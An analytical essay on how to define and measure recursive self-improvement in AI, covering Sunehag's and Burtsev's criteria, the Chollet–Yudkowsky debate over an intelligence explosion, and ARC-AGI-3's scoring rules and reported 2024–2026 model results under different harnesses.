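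Information given to a system and the work it does can replace each other. Suppose a program must find a hidden string of 20 bits by testing candidates in order, and the right string comes last. With no hint it makes 1,048,576 tests. If the instructions contain the first 10 bits, it makes 1,024. A comparison of two systems therefore has to hold the allowance of information fixed, and Sunehag defines a system's grasp of a task as the levels of performance it can reach at each work budget under a fixed allowance. A system with little grasp may still succeed by doing a great deal of work, which he calls grind.

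What a system has stored also affects its grasp. Work-reducing information is retained information that reduces the minimum work needed for the same result, all else being equal. A chess engine's book of analysed openings is an example. A researcher can measure its contribution by removing the book while keeping the engine, the position and the required quality of play the same. A hint about the position does not qualify, because it comes with the task.

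In this framework, inherited priors count in a system's favour because they contribute to its grasp. Sunehag accounts separately for the work of acquiring them, using a quantity called acquisition depth, which he relates to Chollet's measure. Acquisition depth is the least work needed to produce a system with a required capability from a stated starting condition. The instructions for producing the system can be only slightly longer than the shortest program that would do so, which prevents them from containing a finished system. Adapting a language model already trained on a large part of the internet can have a far smaller acquisition depth than training one from nothing. Sunehag's framework requires users to state the starting condition but does not determine which one they should choose.

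He then separates two kinds of progress that both appear as a rising score. In cumulative deepening, a system keeps the products of earlier work and so reaches results that would take more and more work from its original condition. His example is a program that reports whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones as the row grows one bit at a time. A program that starts afresh needs 101 units of work for the hundredth report, while one that has kept its previous answer and its place in the row needs 2. Over 100 reports, the second program uses 200 units, which is 4,950 fewer than starting afresh each time. But it still needs 2 units for every report, so it reaches further without getting any better at taking the next step.

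Recursive gain, the other kind, concerns the task of improving the system. It has two conditions. The first is self-contribution, meaning that the old generation helped to produce the new one. To test it, a researcher replaces some part that the old generation already had and checks whether the production of its successor changes. A part that the successor merely copied does not count. The second condition is that the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work:

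$$w^{\tau^{\Delta},q}_{g_\Delta,\,r_{t+1}}(\lambda) < w^{\tau^{\Delta},q}_{g_\Delta,\,r_t}(\lambda)$$

Here w is the least work, r_t is the old generation and r_{t+1} is its successor. τ^Δ is the task of improving on whichever generation is doing the work, q is the size of the improvement, λ is the information allowance, and g_Δ is a fixed outer program that runs the process. A successor also passes if it makes a larger improvement than the old generation could have made on the same budget.

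The baseline moves with each generation because a fixed score can become easier to reach simply when the successor starts closer to it. The outer program therefore attaches the actual producer to every proposed successor before evaluation, so the improver can't choose a weak system for comparison. When an improver proposes changes at random, Sunehag compares the work needed to reach a chosen probability of success. A system that succeeds once in ten attempts needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and one that succeeds four times in ten needs 5.

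Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement is that recursive gain continues from generation to generation while the outer program, the evaluator and the rule for counting work stay the same. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps, the number of steps needed for an improvement of the same size, under the same allowance, can fall at most 999 times. A longer run requires larger improvements or a different allowance.

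He gives a small example that meets the criterion. A catalogue lists all sixteen four-bit words in an arbitrary order. To find the position of 0000, a program divides the entries by their first bit, then divides the group that begins with 0 by the second bit, and so on until it has isolated the word. It keeps the groups it sets aside, so a later search for 1000 can start from the eight entries that begin with 1. In each round, the program becomes able to find two more words within 37 instructions.

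| Round | Word requested | Catalogue bits read | Words it can now find quickly | Instructions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 30 | 2 | 735 |
| 2 | 1000 | 14 | 4 | 598 |
| 3 | 1100 | 6 | 6 | 525 |
| 4 | 1110 | 2 | 8 | 484 |

Each round makes an improvement of the same size with less work than the round before. If a researcher undoes the first division that a round made, the next round takes as much work as that round did, so the saving comes entirely from the index that the program built. But in the fourth round, 459 of the 484 instructions are bookkeeping that no index can remove, and the process then stops.

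The example also shows how much this criterion differs from Chollet's. The program has recursive gain, but its knowledge covers only one catalogue, and it would be no quicker at learning a card game. All of its gain comes from inherited knowledge, which Chollet's formula would discount. The two criteria agree only when the improvement task itself requires a system to learn unfamiliar things.

### Loops that improve only at AI research

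A loop may not need to get better at unfamiliar tasks at all. Its improver might become better only at AI research, and this might be enough to make progress accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports a similar warning from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither argument involves skill at unrelated tasks such as card games.

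Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives the condition a precise form. He compares what a small advance returns to later research with how much harder it leaves the research that remains:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The recursive gain, a, is how strongly an advance in research capability raises later research productivity. χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Suppose a small advance could make later research 3% more productive, half of that gain survives, and the same advance makes the next one 1% harder. Then R is 1.5, and small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If only a quarter survives, R is 0.75 and they shrink. The condition includes no term for level of intelligence or ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

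A loop can accelerate without faster learning, but that does not mean faster learning is unimportant.

AI research keeps producing new problems, and a successful loop produces them faster. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* lists, among the conditions for its claims, that a change must stay useful as the model, the task and the hardware shift, including shifts that the improvement itself causes. An improver tuned to one kind of model may be of little use on a new kind that it helped to invent. Lenat met this problem with his program AM, whose rules worked for sets but failed once it moved on to number theory. A narrow loop can run quickly for a while, but how long it lasts probably depends on how well its improver handles new research problems.

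### People as the source of the gain

Faster learning is not sufficient either, because people may have caused it. Suppose a laboratory's fifth generation needs 40 examples for a task that took its first generation 100. The loop may have produced this gain, or engineers may have produced it by buying cleaner data or writing a better training algorithm, while the loop did little except tidy the code. The fifth generation learns faster in both cases, but in the second, by Chollet's reasoning about Deep Blue, the intelligence behind the gain belongs to the engineers.

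Definitions differ on whether this disqualifies the loop. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover loops in which humans still do almost all the work. Burtsev also allows human researchers inside the system, and warns that fast growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop feeds itself, since more computing power or staff can also produce it. Such broad definitions suit forecasts of how fast AI will advance, but they are less useful for deciding whether an AI system is improving itself.

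Sunehag's self-contribution test addresses the question directly, and he also counts human and machine work separately. If one improvement takes 1,000 researcher hours and the next takes 400 hours but three times the computation, the laboratory may well move faster, provided that researcher time was the limit. Whether improvement has become more efficient depends on which resource one counts. He also points out that advances can come faster even as each comparable one takes more total work, because more contributors work in parallel and share what they find.

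A loop can produce a faster learner without becoming a better improver. It might discover one excellent learning procedure, install it, and never find another. Its system would permanently gain the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks from 40 examples, which is a real gain. But the improver would be no better than before, and only a swap test could show that it hadn't improved.

### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

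Long before he published his definition, Chollet doubted that such loops could run away. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) described intelligence as a "meta-skill" for gaining new skills and offered a simple model of why research slows down. In the model, a field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with the same amount of effort to spend, and take the best discoveries left. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher scored 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

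He then imagined an AI that builds each discovery into its own code. Every discovery speeds up the search for the next, but each is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The AI's total knowledge therefore levels off, as does the speed-up, and the rate of progress falls towards zero, perhaps after an early burst of exponential growth. This conclusion depends heavily on the fraction being fixed, which his own simulation supports only weakly, since the three figures he reports fall by 61% and then by 21%.

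Chollet made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "seed AI" for a system that starts such an explosion, answered it passage by passage the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The essay argued that general intelligence does not exist. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and concluded that one can only understand intelligence in relation to a specific problem. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, whereas the real world is full of regularities. He compared two ways of predicting a biased coin. One always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is perfect for a coin with that bias but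 useless for most others. The other, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at 50% and, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Within a couple of hundred flips, it comes close to the right figure for any coin. Laplace's rule is a general learner, while the fixed rule has a strong prior for one task. Chollet partly concedes the point in his 2019 paper, where he accepts that the theorem's even spread of problems does not match the problems that matter in our universe. He also sees no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper limit, but still holds that human intelligence is specialised.

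Chollet's other main argument, about bottlenecks, was that a mind is one part of a larger system, which includes a body, tools, other people and a culture, and that civilisation as a whole is what improves itself. He repeated the point in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, saying that improving one part of such a system makes another part the bottleneck. In his view, many people today may be as gifted as Einstein but never meet a problem that lets them show it.

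If he is right, a loop could meet the learning standard and still not speed up. Yudkowsky agreed that bottlenecks exist but denied that they cancel the gain. He guessed that if researchers could think 1,000 times faster while their experiments still ran on ordinary computers, AI research might go 50 times faster. Burtsev's model partly supports both views. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, however much computing power the laboratory adds. As discoveries become harder to find, R can drop below 1 and end the acceleration, at least until a new approach makes more of them possible.

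Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without human games to learn from, and surpassed everything people had worked out about it. He saw no strong reason why an AI could not do the same with scientific reasoning. The example is weaker by Chollet's later definition, because AlphaGo Zero could generate as much experience as it needed by playing against itself, and it mastered only one game. Yudkowsky would answer that this does not matter if practice is easy to generate. Their disagreement then depends on whether AI research can supply such practice with automatic scoring, as Go does. Sunehag reports that companies now build practice tasks of this kind for AI laboratories, with help from experts in each field. These tasks may be enough for work that a program can check, but nobody has an equivalent of Go's final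 score for research whose value takes years to become clear.

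## How ARC-AGI-3 turns learning efficiency into a score

Chollet's definition requires measuring how much experience a system uses, which ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 could not do. Every solver of a given puzzle gets the same few example pairs at the start, and one that finds the rule after the first pair earns the same point as one that needs them all. ARC Prize could therefore report only how many puzzles a system solved and how much money it spent on them.

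A player learns a game's rules by making moves, so the number of moves roughly measures how much experience the player needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), published after a month's trial of the format, separates exploration, the moves a player uses to find out how a game works, from execution, the moves that carry out a plan. In one game, the program that won the trial's competition spent nearly 350 moves clicking on things that did nothing before it learned what it could click, which a score for finishing the level would not have shown.

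### Inside a game

ARC Prize released the full ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, with 135 games that the designers call environments. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, and nothing changes until the player moves. Depending on the game, a move is a press of one of five keys, a click on any cell, or an undo. ARC Prize tells players which kinds of move a game accepts, but not which cells respond to a click.

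The games come with no instructions. ARC Prize's prompt tells an AI model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but the model has to find out for itself what counts as winning. In a public game code-named ls20, for example, the player moves around a map and has to transform a symbol several times until it matches another object, then bring it to that object. A newcomer has to discover that the keys move something, that the symbol can change, and that the goal is to make it match.

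Every game has at least six levels, and the public ones have up to ten. The first is an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier, so a player who understood the first few should need less exploration. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games rely only on core knowledge, which here includes simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. The designers allow no letters or numbers, and no conventions such as green for "go". They also keep the games' informal names secret, because a name might give away the goal.

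### Checking that the games are new and that people can solve them

The designers tested novelty by checking whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If each game alone takes a 400-line program, a joint program of 400 lines or fewer suggests that the games are too alike. The test is similar to Chollet's H(a | b) because it detects when knowledge of one game would help with another. But it only compares ARC-AGI-3 games with one another. The designers also required each game to be unlike existing video games, which is much harder to check.

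Some of the trial games were too easy to beat with random moves, so the designers ran automated players that made up to a million random moves and required that these players not beat any level after the first. They also mapped the positions a player could reach and rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries. They were more lenient with tutorial levels; for example, a random player wins the first level of ls20 about once in 355 tries.

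Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its annual competition. The designers reversed the balance of ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public puzzles for every private one, because they believe reasoning models had trained, by accident or design, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones. The technical report describes the private games as much harder, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects models to score lower on the public ones. A model's score on the public games is therefore a poor guide to its score on the private ones, which could be higher or lower.

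To check that people could solve the games, ARC Prize brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. Participants received at least $115 each, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, with a 30-minute limit, and got the same information as an AI model. According to the technical report, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them independently finished every level.

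### From moves to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. Its formula follows a measure from robot navigation that takes into account both whether a robot arrives and how direct its route was. For each level *l* that the agent completes, the level score compares the human baseline, *h*, with the agent's number of moves, *a*:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

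A level that the agent does not complete scores zero. The score for a game with *n* levels, of which the agent completes the first *k*, is:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \cdot S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The second term is an average of the level scores in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The first term is a cap, the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels. The total score is the plain average over all the games in the set, *D*:

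$$T = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{e \in D} E_e$$

Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent completes the first four.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 7.00 |

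The agent's score is 7/15, or 46.7%, which is below the cap of 10/15, or 66.7%. If the agent had needed only half as many moves as the human on all four levels, each would have scored 1.15 and the average would have been 76.7%, but the cap would have limited the score to 66.7%. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that borrows the formula, explains that extra efficiency on one level can make up for a weak result on another but cannot make up for an unsolved level.

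The designers squared the ratio because they thought a linear score, which gives 50% for twice the human number of moves, was too generous to inefficient play. They score each level separately because levels vary widely in length. In the public game vc33, the first level takes fewer than five moves and the sixth about 50, so the sixth would far outweigh the first in a total for the whole game. Later levels weigh more because they require a fuller understanding of the game, while an agent may get through the first one by luck. The limit of 1.15 keeps one unusual result from dominating the score. Without it, an agent that found a two-move shortcut through a 20-move level would score 100 on that level, compared with 1 for matching the human number of moves.

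Testing a leading model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. In the example, this limit would have stopped the agent after 200 moves on level 5. The designers consider the effect on scores negligible, because a level that takes five times the human number of moves earns 4%. The effect is negligible on the last level an agent would have solved, but it is larger on earlier ones, because an agent must complete each level to reach the next. Suppose an agent needs 60 moves to complete level 2, where the baseline is 10, and would then match the human baseline on levels 3 to 5. Stopping it at 50 moves lowers its score by 80 percentage points.

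### Where the paper and the documentation differ

The technical report prints the level formula as min(1.15, h/a)², with the square outside the brackets. This would allow a level score of up to 1.15 squared, or about 132%, yet the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the current documentation, squares the ratio first and then limits the result to 1.15, as in the formula above. *OPINE-World* (2026), which presents a system for playing the games, recalculates 1,296 level scores from public scorecards and matches them by applying the limit after squaring. An agent therefore gets the full bonus for using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline, rather than the 13% that the printed formula implies.

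The other discrepancy is in the baseline, which at launch was the second-best player's number of moves on each level. ARC Prize changed this on 14 April 2026 and explained why in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In at least one level, a player's first choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline close to the best result partly measured luck. At the same time, ARC Prize raised the limit on level scores from 100% to 115%, because players who were well ahead of the baseline on every other level still lost points for one poor level.

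That post and a later one from September describe the new baseline as the median player. The technical report calls it the "upper-median best" player, and the current documentation defines the upper median. If five people complete a level, the baseline is the third-best result. If four complete it, the baseline is also the third-best, which is the slower of the two middle results. Suppose four people take 10, 14, 20 and 30 moves. The ordinary median is 17, while the upper median is 20. An agent that takes 20 moves scores 100% against the upper median but 72% against the ordinary one. The posts probably use "median" as shorthand, since the documentation still specified the upper median in November 2026, as did two research papers from that autumn, *VISTA* (2026) and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

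Scores from before 14 April are not comparable with later ones. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that ARC Prize also republished 15 of the 25 public games that day, and that the total human baseline for those games rose from 9,215 moves to 10,253. Some of the games had changed, and one gained a sixth level.

### What a move count leaves out

Only moves that act on the game count toward the score. Between moves, an agent can reason for any length of time, and it can write and run code if its harness allows this. *Schema* (2026), for example, has a language model write a program that imitates the game, check it against every move so far, and then search the program for a route to the goal. In one level, the search examined 2,496 positions to find a 15-move plan, and only those 15 moves counted. *OPINE-World* recorded 174 hours of writing and revising such programs in its benchmark runs,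 and that time did not affect the score either.

The designers write that action efficiency combines several resources, including data, time, computation and risk, in one number. It covers data and risk fairly well, because an agent that makes fewer moves has seen less of the game and had fewer chances to lose. But it doesn't capture computation, since an agent can often save moves by computing more. The score therefore penalises brute force only inside the game, and an agent that has built an accurate copy of the game can try every route in the copy without lowering its score.

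Building the accurate copy is arguably the hard part, and the kind of learning the test is meant to measure. But the score doesn't show what that learning cost, so ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost on a separate axis. According to the figures in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model's best run, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. A human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

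The score also doesn't count what a model learned in training. ARC Prize's testing policy sets no limit on the computing power or money spent on training a model beforehand. In Chollet's terms, the score measures something like experience, E, and assumes that people and machines start with similar priors, P. The restriction to core knowledge and the use of private games are meant to make that assumption true. But nobody measures what a language model trained on much of the internet already knows when it starts a new game, so the score cannot distinguish fast learning from prior knowledge.

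Moves are also an imperfect measure of experience. A step along a corridor the player already knows counts as much as the first press of an unknown key. Suppose two levels each have a human baseline of 40 moves. On the first, the shortest solution takes 30 moves, so people used 10 to work out what to do. On the second, the shortest solution takes 5 moves, so people used 35. An agent that needs twice as much exploration as people do would take 50 moves on the first level and 75 on the second. It would score 64% on the first and 28% on the second, although it learns at the same speed relative to people on both. ARC Prize estimates the shortest solutions and could subtract them, but the official score uses the total number of moves.

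### Objections to the human baseline

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%". A pseudonymous forum commenter, momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, called the contrast with AI scores "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had arranged the measure to produce the result they wanted. The 100% is defined as the score of a player who matches the baseline on every level. The baseline for each level may come from a different person, and it leaves out everyone who failed to finish that level. In ARC Prize's own table for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. Only two of 12 players finished one game, sp80, so under the documented rule the baseline for its last level is set by the slower of the two. momom2 estimated from the published graphs, with help from an AI model, that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

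The evidence supports ARC Prize's more careful claim that people can solve every game without training. A fairer description of 100% is the level of a competent first-time player who finishes. The filter also favours games that suit people, since the designers sent back any game that fewer than two testers could finish. This is consistent with Chollet's choice of humans as the reference, but it means the test cannot show whether machines learn other kinds of task faster than people do.

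momom2 also objected to the squaring and the level weights, which together make the score informative mainly when an agent is already close to human performance. The problem is easy to see with low scores. An agent that completes all five levels of a game with four times the human number of moves scores 6.25%. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first level and then gets stuck scores 6.7%. The first has learned the whole game slowly, and the second has learned almost nothing, yet the second ranks higher. Anyone comparing weak systems needs to look at the number of levels completed and the number of moves separately.

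The designers had expected efficiency to separate people from machines even on games that both could finish. By September 2026, ARC Prize reported that efficiency still separated people from brute-force methods, but that leading models tended to play about as efficiently as people once they understood a game. Those models' scores mostly depend on how many levels they complete.

The limit of 1.15 hides further progress at the top of the scale. Suppose a self-improving loop produces one generation that completes every level with 90% of the human number of moves and a later one that needs only 45%. Both would score 100%. *Witness* also reports scores without caps, as well as scores measured against the shortest possible solution instead of a human baseline. Either version would show the difference between the two generations.

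## What reasoning models scored on the ARC tests, 2024 to 2026

Language models improved greatly between 2020 and 2024, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and its successor GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. ARC Prize calls both base models, meaning they answer without first producing a long chain of reasoning.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "Breakthrough High Score" on its blog for a preview of OpenAI's o3. The preview solved 75.7% of the 100 semi-private puzzles when it wrote six chains of reasoning for each one. With 1,024 chains per puzzle, which took about 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5%. OpenAI had trained it on most of the public training puzzles, though not on the semi-private ones.

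ARC Prize later estimated that the expensive run cost about $4,500 per puzzle. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different, much cheaper model that scored 53% at its medium setting. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, so the price of a score near 90% had fallen by a factor of almost 390 in a year. Chollet's formula leaves out computation, so it does not reflect that saving.

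Small models have since caught up with the o3 preview. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of models released between June and November 2026, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 27 billion weights, at 87.5%. The test no longer separates the top models. Ten releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5%, perhaps because they all fail the same one or two puzzles.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-2

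When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, base models scored 0% and reasoning models only a few per cent. The best entry in that year's competition, which closed in November, solved 24% of the private puzzles at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. Commercial models such as Gemini 3 Pro scored higher by then but cost more, and Poetiq's harness raised both the score and the cost further.

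The scores rose quickly in 2026. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July and GPT-6 at 95.0% in September. The highest score listed is 95.8%, by GPT-6.2 in November, which on a set of 120 puzzles is about five short of perfect.

Some models released in 2026 still scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, though the gap had shrunk to a few points for the leading models. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, released in October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Reflection's Beam 1.0, released the same month, scored 74.0% and 23.5%.

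### Below 1% on ARC-AGI-3

AI systems again scored far below humans on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize (2026) reported a best AI score of 0.26% when it launched the test on 25 March. If every semi-private game had six levels, a system could get that score by matching the human baseline on the first level of three of the 55 games and completing no other levels.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.51% as the best score at launch. ARC Prize adopted a slower human baseline in April, which may explain the difference. Either way, the best models had learned almost nothing about the games that helped them complete levels.

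The next models did little better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, but its run on the 55 games cost more than the $10,000 testing limit, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize responded by planning a fixed cost limit for each game.

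A high score on ARC-AGI-2, where models infer rules from finished examples, did not guarantee a high score on ARC-AGI-3, where they must find rules by acting. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, solved 92.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, at its maximum reasoning setting, it scored 7.78% on the semi-private games and 13.33% on the public ones. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, showed a similar gap, with 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's table does not state which harness the Inkling and Claude models used.

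The low score surprised OpenAI because Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the shortfall to the official harness. OpenAI's own harness kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. With this harness, Sol completed all six levels of the game cd82, in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

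Sol scored even higher, 95.35% on the public games, with Schema, a more elaborate harness that has a model plan inside a program imitating the game. Zeng and colleagues first ran Sol at a high setting, then reran every game that scored below 80 at the maximum setting and kept the better result for each. Keeping the better result raises the total, but it can explain only a small part of the difference between 13% and 95%. The model's weights were the same in both cases.

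Models also improved within the month. ARC Prize lists Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, at 30.16%, almost four times Sol's score.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September. By then ARC Prize was testing models under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize ran Astra on the 55 semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort under each harness.

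| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost per game, Standard | Cost per game, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, 34 percentage points above its best result under the Standard harness. On games it solved under both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens under the Provider Adapter and took less than a third of the time.

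The run at maximum effort also cost the least under both harnesses, whereas in 2024 OpenAI raised o3's score by spending far more on each puzzle. This is probably because a model that thinks harder before each move needs fewer moves, and every move requires another request to the model. Scores did not always rise with effort, however, and under the Standard harness the run at low effort scored worse than the run with none.

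OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%. Many people compared this with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the two numbers came from different tests. Sol's score came from the official harness, so the fairer comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. The difference between Astra's two scores came from the harness. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still eightfold in eight weeks, on games that neither the company nor the model could study in advance.

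ARC Prize now reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory its maker designed for it.

### How Astra played

Astra also generally worked out the games in fewer moves than people. In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average.

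A typical person who finishes a level meets the baseline about half the time, while Astra beat it nearly every time. This is the strongest result so far on what ARC-AGI-3 was designed to measure, although the score doesn't account for how much Astra had learned in training.

The replays give some idea of how Astra saved moves. It kept notes in a shorthand it had invented for the games. In s5i5, a game in which the player can lengthen and shorten mechanisms, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms, and the note is a plan for changing them in a fixed order. Another note in the same game listed the coordinates of the cell to click for each operation, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In a different game, wa30, Astra used a single line to record the turn number, the player's position, the direction the player faced and that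 the player was carrying nothing.

ARC Prize had seen other models write notes like these, but found Astra's more precise and denser. The shorthand records what a player needs to know after the first few moves: what the objects are, how they affect one another and what to do next, though it is not a full programming language. A short and accurate description of the rules lets a player plan a whole level without testing moves on the board.

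ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run its own code. Astra built tools for each game, including programs for reading the board, predicting the next position and searching for a route. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another for the patrols as it met new rules. A further program checked its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the work of the model and its tools together.

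### What a game cost

Astra's best run cost $342 per game, about 27 times what ARC Prize paid a human tester before bonuses. That comparison is a little unfair to Astra, which finished almost everything, while people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games. If people finished the semi-private games at the same rate, each finished human game would have cost about $35 with the $5 bonus, and Astra's price would be about ten times that.

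ARC Prize also priced the electricity that a brain uses. At 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a tester's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth per game. Astra's bill is roughly 500,000 times larger, but the comparison is poor because a company's prices also cover chips, buildings and staff. The testers' fees are a poor comparison too, because they mostly pay people for their time. By either measure, people solved games more cheaply than Astra in September 2026, though Astra needed fewer moves.

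ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra on the semi-private games cost about $359,000 in total. Even at the price of the cheapest run, a self-improving loop that scored each of a few hundred proposed changes on all 55 games would spend millions of dollars on testing.

### The models of late 2026

By November, models from three companies had scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's table. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the December results, gives scores under the Standard harness for three of the models.

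| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, score in ARC Prize's table | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 91.3% | 97.46% | 49.8% |

Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5% with provider adapters. Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but Claude Fable 5.2 led by about 11 points under the Standard harness. Argon lost almost half of its score when it had to rely on its own notes. The Standard harness therefore still separates models that score nearly the same with their makers' memory features.

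GPT-6.2's gain over GPT-6 under the Standard harness was also modest. The score rose from 62.7% to 70.3% in eleven weeks, whereas it had risen 55 points in eight weeks from Sol to Astra. Scores under the Provider Adapter can't be used to judge whether progress had slowed, because GPT-6 was already within a tenth of a point of the maximum.

### The 2026 competition

The annual ARC Prize competition excludes commercial models such as GPT and Claude because entrants must run their programs on the competition's computers without internet access. Entrants must publish their code to win a prize. ARC Prize has described the computing budget as $50 for 120 evaluation puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

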